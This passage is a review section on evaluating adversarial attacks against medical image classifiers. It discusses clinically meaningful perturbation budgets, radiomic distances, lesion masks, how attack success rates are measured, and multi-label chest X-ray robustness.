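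## Proposals for a clinically meaningful budget

A clinically meaningful budget should allow only pixel changes that leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. Other changes, whether from an attacker or a faulty detector, do not reveal a weakness in the classifier. The budget should also include every change an attacker could make without altering the correct diagnosis. Otherwise, a classifier may pass the test and then fail on a change the testers left out.

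Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, express the requirement that the diagnosis stay the same as an equation. Their network looks for faint inserts in CT scans of a phantom, a plastic test object. An altered image x′ must satisfy h(x′) = h(x), where h(x) is the class and position that a human observer would report for image x. For a patient's scan, h has to describe what the image shows. It cannot be a biopsy result, because that would stay the same even if an attack erased the tumour from the image.

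Three changes to a 224 × 224 crop of a mammogram are useful for testing any proposed budget:

- One pixel in the black margin outside the breast turns white. Anyone can see the dot, but the diagnosis stays the same, so the budget should admit it.
- Four pixels of tissue grey replace the only speck of calcium. The image no longer shows the finding, so the budget should exclude this.
- Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by at most one grey level out of 255. The findings remain, so the budget should admit it.

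A real attacker could erase the speck. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) considers such edits more dangerous than faint noise, because a radiologist who reviews a noisy image will notice that the software's answer does not match the visible findings. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova and colleagues) considers small, bounded noise the more likely attack, since it always looks realistic, while erasing or adding a disease convincingly is difficult. Whichever attack is more likely, a classifier that receives only the image cannot recover a finding that has been erased, so protection against erased findings has to come from elsewhere, such as digital signatures.

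### Limits based on what people can see

The most obvious proposal is to allow any change that a person cannot see. Bortsova and colleagues tried L∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.06 on retinal images, chest X-rays and lymph node tissue. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0.02 is about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. The three first authors compared a sample of original and attacked images side by side for each limit and kind of image.

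They also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM) for all the images. For two image regions a and b, it is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

where μ is a region's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance of the two regions, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical regions score 1. Software usually computes the index in a small window around every pixel and averages the results.

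At a limit of 0.02, the three authors could see a subtle change on X-rays but almost none on retinal or tissue images. They used 0.02 for all three image types because it was the largest limit at which the changes were no more than subtle, and because attacks transferred much better than at 0.01. This was reasonable for comparing attacks, but a limit chosen partly because attacks succeed under it is a poor basis for judging how vulnerable a classifier is.

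SSIM did not settle the question either. Bortsova and colleagues point out that it has no accepted threshold below which a change becomes visible. Averaging also makes the index almost insensitive to sparse changes. With windows of 11 × 11 pixels, one altered pixel affects 121 of the 50,176 windows in a 224 × 224 image. If similarity fell to zero in all 121, the average would still be 0.998. Under the same assumption, erasing the four-pixel speck would affect at most 144 windows and leave an average of at least 0.997.

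Their experiment included a control that could help in choosing a limit. They shuffled each adversarial change randomly across the image and measured the classifier's AUC again. The results below are for FGSM.

| Images | No change | Shuffled, 0.02 | Shuffled, 0.06 | Attack, 0.02 | Attack, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
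| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

At a limit of 0.06, even shuffled changes noticeably harmed the classification of retinal images, so some of the attack's effect came from poorer image quality. A tester could set the limit below the point where shuffled changes begin to do harm, but that point reflects the network's tolerance of noise rather than a doctor's. Changes were easiest to see on X-rays, whereas shuffled changes did the most harm on retinal images.

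Bortsova and colleagues recommended a blinded study with medical experts but did not conduct one. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, ran a reader study with five breast imaging specialists, although their altered images were very different. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms showing cancer. The altered images fooled their diagnostic classifier in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly.

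The readers first judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They then studied 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference side by side. Finally, they judged another 440 mammograms, half of them altered.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
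| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The share of altered images spotted is misleading without the last column. Before training, the least experienced reader identified 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the real ones, so their performance was little better than guessing. The reader with 12 years' experience identified only 35% of the altered images but accepted almost every real one. Image size also affected detection, though not consistently. When two of the readers judged smaller versions, the detection rate before training rose from 29% to 61% for one and fell from 51% to 31% for the other.

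These images show why a diagnostic budget should not depend on visibility. Before training, three of the five readers missed more than half of the alterations, so a rule that admitted whatever most readers overlook would admit many images in which cancer had appeared or disappeared. The classifier's new answer was often correct for the altered image. Zhou and colleagues gave the altered images the opposite labels, and by those labels the classifier's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. The rule would also exclude the harmless white dot in the margin. Of these three kinds of change, it correctly handles only the faint change to every pixel.

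Asking radiologists for a diagnosis would test whether a change to an image is clinically meaningful. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes a study of this type, though without an attacker. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams and decided whether each breast had cancer. A low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, blurred every exam by a different amount for each radiologist. Testers could use the same design to find the strongest change that leaves diagnoses intact for each kind of finding. They would need more cases, because the cancerous breasts contained only 26 microcalcifications and 21 masses. Missing one microcalcification would lower their detection rate by almost four percentage points.

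Such a study would also have to include the worst changes that the proposed budget permits. Random changes would almost never cover a small finding, so a budget that is too permissive could pass. Testers should try to erase or imitate findings within the limit and show the results to radiologists who do not know which images are altered. If none of 300 such images led to a different diagnosis, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be about 1%. Testers would also have to allow for radiologists who change their diagnosis when they read an unaltered image twice.

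### Limits based on image content

A budget could instead limit changes to the features that make an image look like a real scan. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) introduced a distance based on such features to compare sets of medical images, such as real scans and generated ones. It uses 464 radiomic features, which are predefined numerical descriptions of brightness and texture that researchers have long used in diagnostic models. Software calculates each feature over the whole image, in some cases after filters separate coarse structure from fine detail.

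The method then scales each feature by its spread in a reference set and summarises each set of images by its average feature vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance between two sets is

d = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½])

and FRD is its logarithm. The first term is large when the sets differ on average, and the second when their features vary differently.

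FRD needs some adaptation to serve as an attack budget, because an attacker alters one image at a time. With one image on each side, the covariances vanish and d becomes the distance between two feature vectors. A single image has no spread to scale the features by, so testers need a larger reference set, and Konz and colleagues warn that values are comparable only when that set stays the same. An FRD limit of 0.05 corresponds to d = 1.05, but a program that leaves out the logarithm would apply a limit of d = 0.05, which is 21 times as strict. The published values are also hard to interpret as logarithms, because those for image generators run from 6.3 to 71.3, and the largest would imply a distance of about 10³¹.

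FRD is very sensitive to some changes that people cannot see. Konz and colleagues attacked classifiers on seven radiology datasets with FGSM, and FRD separated the attacked sets from the clean ones in almost every case, often even at an attack strength of 1/255. This sensitivity is useful for detecting attacks, but a budget based on FRD may exclude faint changes that fool the classifier and leave the diagnosis intact, which a test should include. The same features perfectly separated breast MRI scans from two manufacturers' scanners, although the images looked very similar. Two acceptable scans of one patient could therefore be further apart in these features than an original and its adversarial version.

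The evidence linking FRD to human judgement is weak so far. Three specialists rated the realism of 90 synthetic mammograms, and FRD correlated with their ratings at about −0.65, so sets with a smaller distance tended to look more real. But the correlation is based on six points, one for each combination of dataset and view, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Realism ratings also do not show whether the diagnosis had changed.

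*On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) used FRD to limit attacks. The attacks were found with a particle swarm, which moves a population of candidate changes towards the best ones found so far. The search tried to keep FRD low while pushing the classifier's output as far as possible from its original answer. When FRD had to be 0.05 or less, attacks largely failed on several medical imaging models. The paper concluded that radiomic realism sets an "intrinsic feasibility boundary" on adversarial examples.

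A failed search is not enough evidence for that conclusion. The swarm search did not use gradients, and it changed the strengths of wave patterns, like those JPEG uses, instead of changing pixels directly. Changing a single pixel this way requires adjusting many patterns together, so the search was poorly suited to finding sparse attacks. Testing the claim would require several searches, including some that use gradients and some that change pixels directly.

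Another reason to doubt an intrinsic boundary is that FRD describes a 224 × 224 greyscale image, which has 50,176 values, with only 464 numbers. A small change to the image can lower the disease score while leaving all 464 features the same to first order, unless the score's gradient is a linear combination of the features' gradients. If the score's gradient pointed in a random direction, removing the part that affects the features would reduce its squared length by less than 1% on average. The real reduction may be larger, since networks respond to texture and some radiomic features jump when a pixel moves from one brightness category to another. A small change also may not be enough to alter the label. Still, limiting 464 features leaves an attacker a great deal of freedom.

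In the CT phantom study, Balli and colleagues changed up to 75% of their network's classifications with gradient-based perturbations that they describe as visually imperceptible. Most overall image statistics stayed stable, but some texture features shifted consistently when an attack succeeded. A strict limit on those features might therefore stop these attacks, though an attacker who knew about the limit could try to avoid shifting them.

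No published test seems to show how FRD responds to a single altered pixel, but the features it is computed from give some indication. Turning one black pixel white changes the average brightness of a 224 × 224 image by 0.00002, but it can greatly change features that describe extremes, such as the maximum or the kurtosis, which grows when a few values lie far from the rest. If, after a filter for fine detail, the image's values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, a single value of 0.25 raises their kurtosis from 3 to about 10.5.

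The effect depends on what else the image contains, but very little on whether the altered pixels matter to the diagnosis. Adding or erasing a sharp, bright point changes these features much less if the image already has many. A change of the same size affects average brightness equally in the margin and in the breast, and texture features measure how neighbouring pixels relate, regardless of where in the body they lie. An FRD limit could therefore allow the erased calcium speck in one mammogram and exclude the harmless white dot in another.

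Changes could also be defined by what a radiology report would mention. *CoRPA* (2025) alters clinical concepts in a report to imitate findings that a reader overlooked or misidentified, then generates a matching chest X-ray. The test covered seven leading models from a chest X-ray competition. Clinicians can understand such a change more easily than a norm. However, if the new report and the generated image both leave out a disease, a classifier that answers "normal" is right about that image. Concept-based changes are useful for testing how models handle clinically plausible mistakes, but a budget based on them would need a check that the original finding is still in the image.

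### Limits inside and outside the lesion

None of these measures takes account of where the finding is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, did use location, in an attack that changes only the lesion. A segmentation network draws the lesion's outline, a second network generates the changes, and a mask removes everything outside the outline:

x′ = x + M · G(x)

where G(x) is the generated change and M is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues wanted to disturb the features that matter most for the diagnosis and to avoid leaving conspicuous traces in the rest of the image.

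With two classes, the attack succeeded on average in 37.44% of cases on skin images and 89.00% on retinal images. The size of the allowed change is unclear because the paper gives a limit of 0.01 in its general settings and 0.1 in its comparison of attacks. If both limits are on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels. A change of 25 levels inside a faint lesion could alter what a dermatologist sees, but a change of 2.5 levels probably would not.

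Li and colleagues also tried to preserve texture, using local binary patterns, which record only which of a pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright as it is. In the patch of tissue used earlier to illustrate the median filter, the centre pixel was surrounded by values from 98 to 104. Raising it to 105 produces the same patterns as raising it to 255, because both values are brighter than all the neighbours. The texture term therefore cannot distinguish a nearly invisible change from a white pixel, and only the separate limit on brightness keeps the change small.

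Restricting changes to the lesion makes the attack harder to notice but concentrates it where changes are most likely to alter the correct diagnosis. For a fair test, it is often better to forbid changes to the lesion and a border around it, so that the disease stays visible and a "normal" label is an error. Attackers may still have many vulnerable pixels available, since most of those in the line drawings that Kügler and colleagues searched exhaustively lay away from the instrument. This budget would allow the white dot in the margin but not the erased speck.

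A budget that forbids changes to the lesion would not work for every image. A healthy scan has no lesion to protect, so an attacker could draw a convincing one anywhere, and on a mammogram a few added specks could turn a single calcification into a suspicious cluster. Changes outside the lesion therefore still need limits on size and contrast. In a widespread disease such as emphysema, little of the lung may lie outside the protected area. The budget also depends on accurate outlines. The segmentation network in *LatAtk* had a Dice score of about 0.90 on skin lesions. If the true and predicted outlines enclosed equal areas, about 10% of a typical lesion would be unprotected. A wider border would help, but it would also exclude more harmless changes.

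### Limits based on scanners, displays and compression

Another approach is to base the budget on variation that hospitals already accept. Two scans of the same phantom differ slightly because of noise, so a tester could measure this difference and limit an attacker to changes no larger. Similar limits could come from the smallest brightness step a radiologist can see on a calibrated display, or from the quality loss radiologists accept when a hospital compresses its images. No published study appears to have derived an attack budget for a diagnostic classifier in any of these ways.

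Scanner noise would give a sensible scale for the budget. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. In a 224 × 224 image, noise alone will put about three pixels more than 20 levels from their true value, so one more pixel that was off by 20 levels would look ordinary. A limit of 20 levels per pixel would satisfy the requirement about the diagnosis, because an attacker could not erase a speck of calcium that is 80 levels, or 16 standard deviations, brighter than the surrounding tissue. But a white pixel on tissue at level 100 is off by 155 levels, so the limit would also exclude the conspicuous pixels that most one-pixel attacks use, and with them much of what an attacker could do.

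The result changes if the tester converts the same noise into an L2 budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has an L2 norm of about 4.4 over the whole image. Turning one black pixel white has a norm of only 1, so the budget would allow both the white dot and the erased speck. Matching the total amount of noise is therefore not enough, because an attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels.

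An attacker can also arrange small changes in patterns that real noise almost never produces. If testers allow every pixel to change by 20 levels because a few noisy pixels do, the attacker may shift thousands of neighbouring pixels in the same direction and create a visible shadow. A noise-based budget should therefore limit two things that ordinary norms do not: how many pixels can change by a given amount, and how similar the changes to neighbouring pixels can be.

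Repeat scans of patients would include movement and breathing as well as noise, and each extra X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation. Scanning a phantom avoids both problems. Balli and colleagues used CT images of a phantom scanned at eight doses, from 4.4 to 10.2 mGy. Noise typically falls with the square root of the dose, so it should be about 1.5 times as strong at the lowest dose as at the highest. Human observers had also marked the inserts they could see. Balli and colleagues limited their attacks by ordinary norms, but data like these could show how much noise hides an insert of a given size.

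The DICOM standard offers a starting point for display-based limits. Its greyscale display function divides a wide range of brightness into 1,023 just-noticeable differences, the smallest steps that an average observer should detect. If a calibrated display covered 600 of these steps between black and white, each of an image's 256 grey levels would span about 2.3 steps. A limit of one step would then exclude any change in grey level, even the faint one that some attacks make to every pixel. However, the steps were defined using a striped pattern on a uniform background, and an observer may need much more contrast to detect a single pixel in textured tissue. Testers would have to measure that threshold separately, and it would still reflect visibility rather than the effect on the diagnosis.

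Compression has the advantage that radiologists have already judged its effect on diagnosis, and some professional bodies recommend different maximum ratios for different kinds of image. A tester could compress many images at an accepted ratio, record the errors and use them as a limit. But doctors have accepted only the errors that compression normally makes, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful arrangement of errors of the same size. Mouton and colleagues tested degraded images, including some with JPEG compression, separately from attacked ones.

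### The case for simple norms

These difficulties help explain why researchers keep using simple norms. A norm needs no radiologist, lesion outline or reference set, and anyone can calculate it in the same way. A program can enforce an L∞ limit just by clipping each changed value to the permitted range. An FRD limit requires calculating hundreds of features for each candidate, and a search may test thousands of candidates per image.

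Simple limits also make results easier to compare. Mouton and colleagues applied a limit of 4/255 to five kinds of medical image and used AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. If every team wrote its own clinical budget, a developer could make a classifier look robust by defining the budget narrowly. Norms are also precise enough to support a certificate's worst-case guarantee, but nobody can prove anything about "changes a radiologist would accept" until those changes are defined mathematically.

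Using the same numerical limit does not make two tests clinically equivalent. Bortsova and colleagues could see changes on X-rays at a limit where changes to retinal images were almost invisible. A limit applied to tiny images, like those of Mouton and colleagues, may also mean something different on a full-sized scan. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found that even within chest X-rays, conclusions about robustness changed with the dataset, the network and the measure. They argue that earlier studies had ignored the peculiarities of medical images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* argues that a success rate alone does not reflect how strong the changes were or how the altered image looked. A robustness certificate is also clinically misleading if its limit includes changes that remove the signs of disease from the image.

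A clinical budget can still be built from simple norms. A tester might allow three altered pixels, none within 2 mm of a finding and none changed by more than 40 brightness levels. An attack program can enforce these conditions, and a verification program could in principle prove that no permitted change alters the label. Radiologists would have to set the limits through blinded diagnosis instead of copying them from work on photographs. Testers could also report a conventional norm limit to keep their results comparable with older ones.

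### A calcium speck and a large effusion

Even carefully measured numbers are unlikely to suit every kind of image. A microcalcification is small and bright, while a pleural effusion can be large and faint. When a patient lies on their back, the fluid may spread out behind the lung and appear as a slight haze. Suppose the microcalcification covers four pixels and is 80 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, while the effusion covers 8,000 pixels and is 10 levels brighter than the rest of the lung.

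| Permitted change | Calcium speck | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, any value | Can disappear | 0.05% of its area can change |
| Every pixel, up to 5 levels | Keeps at least 70 levels of contrast | Can disappear |

To hide the effusion, an attacker darkens it by five levels and brightens the surrounding lung by five. Under the common limit of 4/255, the attacker could still remove eight of the ten levels that separate the effusion from the lung. A limit on the number of changed pixels protects the effusion but not the speck, while a limit on the size of each change protects only the speck. The two findings therefore need different kinds of limit as well as different numbers.

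The number of pixels also depends on how much the software shrinks the image. The original mammograms that Zhou and colleagues used had pixels 0.07 mm apart. A speck 0.3 mm wide is about four pixels across at that resolution, about two in their larger altered images, and less than a quarter of a pixel if software shrinks the longest side from 4,096 pixels to 224. A budget in millimetres would apply to all of these versions, although a classifier that receives only the smallest may not be able to detect the speck.

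Applying the strictest limit to all images would prevent attacks from erasing either finding, but it would make many tests too easy. Protecting a four-pixel speck might mean allowing only one or two altered pixels. On a chest X-ray, 30 isolated pixels scattered across a large effusion would probably not change a radiologist's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 30 pixels to hide emphysema from their classifier, and a universal limit of two would exclude every successful attack they counted.

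## How susceptibility is measured and what regulators ask for

Even after testers agree on a budget and attack every image in a test set, they have to report the results in a way that others can compare. Morshed and colleagues found that most studies of one-pixel attacks reported an attack success rate. Some also reported the drop in confidence, and others the number of queries or the time per image.

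### The measures in use

Researchers use five main measures:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker intended.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.
- **Smallest successful pixel count:** the fewest changed pixels with which a search altered the label of a given image.
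- **Confidence change:** the difference between the correct class's score before and after the attack.
- **Query count:** the number of requests to the victim model before the first success.

Accuracy under attack depends on both how well a classifier diagnoses and how well it resists the attack. Suppose classifier A labels 95% of images correctly before an attack and 81% afterwards, while classifier B goes from 82% to 80%. A is still slightly more accurate, but the attack changed about 15% of its correct answers and about 2% of B's. A hospital that expects every image to be attacked would choose A, although a researcher studying susceptibility would call B more robust.

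A change in confidence is hard to interpret without the starting score. Falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.60 to 0.51 are both 0.09. But if the classifier converts its raw output z to a score with the usual sigmoid function, the first fall lowers z by 2.4 and the second by less than 0.4. The attack changed the classifier's output far more for the first image, although the second is now much closer to changing its label. Reporting z, or the remaining distance to the threshold, would show both.

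Pixel counts and query counts exist only for images on which the attack succeeded, so an average leaves out the most resistant images. The average that Wang and colleagues reported for skin lesions had this flaw. A median avoids it if the attack succeeded on more than half of the images, because a tester can treat every failure as larger than any recorded count and still find the median over all the images.

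### One test of 1,000 images

The success rate causes the most confusion, because researchers divide by different numbers. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, the classifier mislabels 100 before any attack. A one-pixel search then changes the label of 90 of the other 900. As a control, the tester changes one randomly chosen pixel in each image, which changes 18 of the 900 correct labels.

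| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images wrong after the attack | (100 + 90) / 1,000 | 19% |
| Loss of accuracy | 90 / 1,000 | 9 points |
| Correct labels changed by the attack | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Correct labels changed by a random pixel | 18 / 900 | 2% |
| Excess due to the attack | (90 − 18) / 900 | 8% |

A paper could report the success rate as either 19%, the share of all images mislabelled after the attack, or 10%, the share of correct labels that the attack changed. The difference is larger for a weak classifier. If the classifier had mislabelled 400 of 1,000 images before the attack, and the attack had changed the labels of 60 of the other 600, the attack would still have changed 10% of the correct labels, but 46% of all images would be mislabelled.

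Calculating an attack's success rate over only the images that the classifier first labelled correctly isolates the effect of the attack, provided the tester counts all of them. For IBM's mitosis detector, leaving out the searches that stopped early raised the rate from 64% to 91%.

The control also needs a stated number of attempts, because a search that makes 10,000 queries has many more chances to succeed than a single random pixel. Part of the search's 8% excess therefore comes from trying more pixels. To measure what evolution or gradients add, the tester would have to give random search the same 10,000 queries. Both controls take little compute compared with training a classifier.

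Testers comparing two classifiers also have to decide which images to count. Each classifier gets different images right before the attack. If each is tested only on those images, one that got the hard images wrong is judged only on the easier ones. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the two on the images that both labelled correctly before the attack.

### A curve for each kind of error

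A single rate describes one pixel budget. A curve can show how the rate grows as the attacker changes more pixels. For images of class c, such as "disease", the tester calculates

S_c(k, Q) = n_c(k, Q) / N_c

where N_c is the number of images of that class that the classifier first labelled correctly, and n_c(k, Q) is the number whose label the search changed by altering at most k pixels with at most Q queries. The curve starts at zero when k = 0, because errors made before the attack don't count.

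Suppose that the 900 correctly labelled images in the example show 300 patients with disease and 600 without. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the results might look like this:

| Pixels changed, at most | Disease-to-normal | Normal-to-disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 of 300 (25%) | 15 of 600 (2.5%) |
| 3 | 105 of 300 (35%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| 10 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| 30 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

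The overall one-pixel rate of 10% does not show the tenfold difference between the two directions, and it depends on the proportion of diseased images in the test set. If 1% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the same classifier would have an overall rate of about 2.7%. The rate for each direction would stay the same, as long as the clinic's images resembled those in the test.

The curve can never fall as k grows. If a search finds a successful pixel at k = 1, the image also counts as changed at k = 3, even if a separate three-pixel search fails. This rule would have removed the dips in the COVID-19 results of Tsai, Lin and Lee. A tester can also draw the curve for several values of Q. If the curve still rises when Q increases from 10,000 to 100,000 queries, the search has probably missed vulnerable images.

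Two classifiers' curves can cross. One might resist single-pixel attacks well but fail on most images when 30 pixels are changed, while another fails on a few images at one pixel and on hardly any more at 30. Ranking them at k = 1 would then give the opposite order from ranking them at k = 30, and the tester would have to decide which budget matters for the diagnosis. The clinical limits on position and contrast apply here too.

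Like any success rate, the curve is only a lower limit on the share of vulnerable images. Certificates for the same classifier, if available, give an upper limit. For example, if 70% of the correctly labelled images have a certificate of at least ten pixels, at most 30% can be vulnerable at k = 10. The gap between the two limits is the share of images whose vulnerability remains unknown.

### A success rate that hardly changes with the budget

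*Beyond Attack Success Rate* seems at first to show that budget size hardly matters. The study tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on images of skin, tissue, retinas and chests, using seven gradient-based attacks and five L∞ limits from 2/255 to 32/255. It tried the adversarial images made with each network on every other network in the same family, for a total of 3,500 combinations.

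Although the largest limit was 16 times the smallest, the success rate barely moved.

| Networks | Attacker's access | Success rate across the five limits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | White-box | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional | Transfer | 75.5–79.0% |
| Transformers | White-box | 99.5–100.0% |
| Transformers | Transfer | 91.4–92.8% |

The paper concludes that attack success is largely independent of the size and visibility of the change. The networks were trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the medical tasks, which may be a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. They had not learned to turn an image into a diagnosis, so many of their answers were probably wrong before the attack. Uniform guessing would be wrong 80% of the time on the five retinal classes, 86% on the seven skin classes and 89% on the nine tissue classes.

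The success rate counted every image that was wrong after the attack, like the 19% in the example above. The paper gives no accuracy for unaltered images, so a reader cannot subtract the earlier errors. The published curve for transfer attacks on the convolutional networks is almost flat, rising from 75.5% at the smallest limit to 79.0% at the largest. If those networks had already mislabelled 74% of the images, the attacks would have changed about 6% of the correct labels at the smallest limit and 19% at the largest.

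The results for individual attacks also suggest that many of the counted successes were errors the classifier made before the attack. In the transfer tests, every method based on a single network succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time, whether it took one gradient step or used a much more elaborate procedure. Attacks of such different strength would normally have different success rates, but a large number of earlier errors would hide the differences.

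Earlier errors cannot explain the whole result, because white-box attacks on the convolutional networks scored at least 14 points higher than transfer attacks. Access to the gradients clearly produced additional errors. The curve may be flat here because the smallest limit was already enough. Ma and colleagues had cut the accuracy of trained medical classifiers to below 0.5% with a limit of only 1/255. Testing a limit of zero, or several limits below 2/255, would distinguish between the two explanations.

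The study found that attack success was almost uncorrelated with L2 size (r = 0.03) and with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (r = −0.04). Those two measures had a perfect inverse rank correlation, which was inevitable because the ratio is calculated from the L2 size. The near-zero correlations add little information beyond the flat curve. The paper is right that testers should report more than a success rate, but the first addition should be accuracy before the attack.

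### The sensitivity of single images

The smallest successful change measures how sensitive each image is, whereas a success rate describes a whole test set. In oncology, researchers have used this measure to find images that a classifier is likely to get wrong even without an attack. They trained networks to recognise malignancy on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, and measured the smallest dense change that flipped each image's predicted label. They then set aside the most sensitive fifth of the test images and calculated accuracy on the rest. The last column below is derived from the other two.

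| Images | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, less sensitive 80% | Implied accuracy, most sensitive 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 81.3% | 52% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 80.1% | 62% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 98.8% | 73% |

On the most sensitive CT images, the network did little better than chance. A hospital could use the attack to test how easily the network's classification of an image changes, and send the most sensitive images to a radiologist instead of relying on the software. It could do this without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the images.

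Sorting images by the network's ordinary confidence scores, which already indicate the margin, might pick out many of the same cases as the sensitivity test without extra computation. The test is worth its computing time only if it also catches images on which the network is confident but fragile.

Images can also be ranked by the number of pixels an attacker must change to flip their classification. Those that need only one would come first, followed by those that need two or three. Nobody appears to have checked whether this ranking agrees with one based on dense changes. The earlier experiments give reason to doubt that it does, since networks fooled by dense attacks sometimes resisted one-pixel attacks.

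### Several diseases on one X-ray

The formula for the curve assumes that each image has one correct label. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that chest X-rays break this assumption in ways that researchers had overlooked in most tests. Of 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2021, nine reduced the task to two classes, nine tested a single architecture, and all 16 used only one chest X-ray dataset.

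Patients can have several diseases at once, so a classifier may name a real but secondary disease first. Experts also disagree about what an image shows. CheXpert, one of the collections in the study, has a separate value for uncertain findings. Ghamizi and colleagues note that one physician may regard a classifier's answer as an error caused by an attack while another accepts it as legitimate.

They proposed a measure called k-robust accuracy. Here k is a number of diseases, not pixels. For each attacked image it compares the k labels with the highest true values and the k labels with the highest predicted scores:

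acc_k = |true top k ∩ predicted top k| / k

If an X-ray shows effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, and the attacked classifier ranks effusion, nodule and infiltration highest, its score for k = 3 is 2/3. Under an ordinary success rate, the whole image would count as a failure.

The study covered 18 diseases and seven models. In one test, Ghamizi and colleagues used changes of up to 1/255 to attack six networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different collections. Three of these networks are enough to show how the choice of k affects the ranking. "Own" means the attack used the network's own gradients, and "other" is the average for images made with the other five networks.

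| Training images | k = 1, own | k = 1, other | k = 3, own | k = 3, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Three collections combined | 4.8% | 2.4% | 32.1% | 36.3% |

The NIH network looks the most robust at k = 1, but at k = 3 the network trained on the combined collections is more robust. Ghamizi and colleagues took the large differences as evidence that earlier claims of 100% attack success do not hold for chest X-rays in general.

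The table also gives reason to doubt the measure. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do much more damage than one borrowed from another network, yet the scores are nearly equal, and on the combined network at k = 1 the borrowed attack did more. Either the attacks transferred almost perfectly or the scores were low to begin with, and the result tables list no scores for unaltered images. The definition of the measure could itself produce low scores. A healthy patient has a true value of zero for every disease, so the "true top three" is whatever order the program gives to tied labels. More than half of the NIH collection shows no disease. A patient with one disease has the same problem with second and third place.

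Search effort may also have affected these results. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the score for k = 3 fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected. But the score for k = 1 rose with a larger budget, from 3.84% to 8.06%. They suspected that 25 steps were too few to explore the larger space.

Their third objection is about harm, since confusing two diseases that need different treatments matters more than confusing two that need the same one. They counted how often diseases appear together in the NIH collection and directed the attack towards those least likely to appear with the predicted disease. Infiltration often occurs with atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax, so an attack on an image with infiltration would push the prediction towards pneumothorax. Under these attacks, the k = 1 score of the NIH network fell from 13.78% to 2.69%.

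Their RISK measure multiplies the network's scores after the attack by the rarity of each combination. It did not correlate with the usual error measures, which supports the case for reporting risk separately. But rarity is a poor substitute for harm, because two diseases that often occur together can still need different treatment, and a rare pair may lead to the same next test. The measure also compares diseases only with each other and has no entry for "normal", so it leaves out the danger of a missed finding. Clinicians would have to supply a table of harms to fix these problems.

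### Whether false findings matter

The chest physician whom Tsai, Lin and Lee interviewed for *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* considered only disease-to-normal errors a threat. He thought a patient given a false finding or the wrong diagnosis would probably receive further tests or treatment, and doctors would have a good chance of correcting the mistake, whereas a patient whom the software declares healthy may go home.

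He also thought that an X-ray labelled "infiltration" was normal, and that ordinary muscle may have misled whoever labelled it. If he was right, an attack that changed the classifier's answer to "normal" would have corrected an error but still counted as a dangerous success. His view is useful, but it is one doctor's opinion and depends on assumptions about what happens after the classifier gives its answer.

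Further tests can do harm. A CT scan adds radiation, and a needle biopsy of a supposed lung nodule can cause a pneumothorax. Patients also wait, worry and take up appointments that others need. If false alarms become common, staff may start to ignore the software even when it is right.

False findings can also be much more numerous. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease, and a fault changes 1% of the answers in each direction. On average, it hides half a case and creates almost 100 false findings. Total harm is then proportional to

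π S_D w_D + (1 − π) S_N w_N

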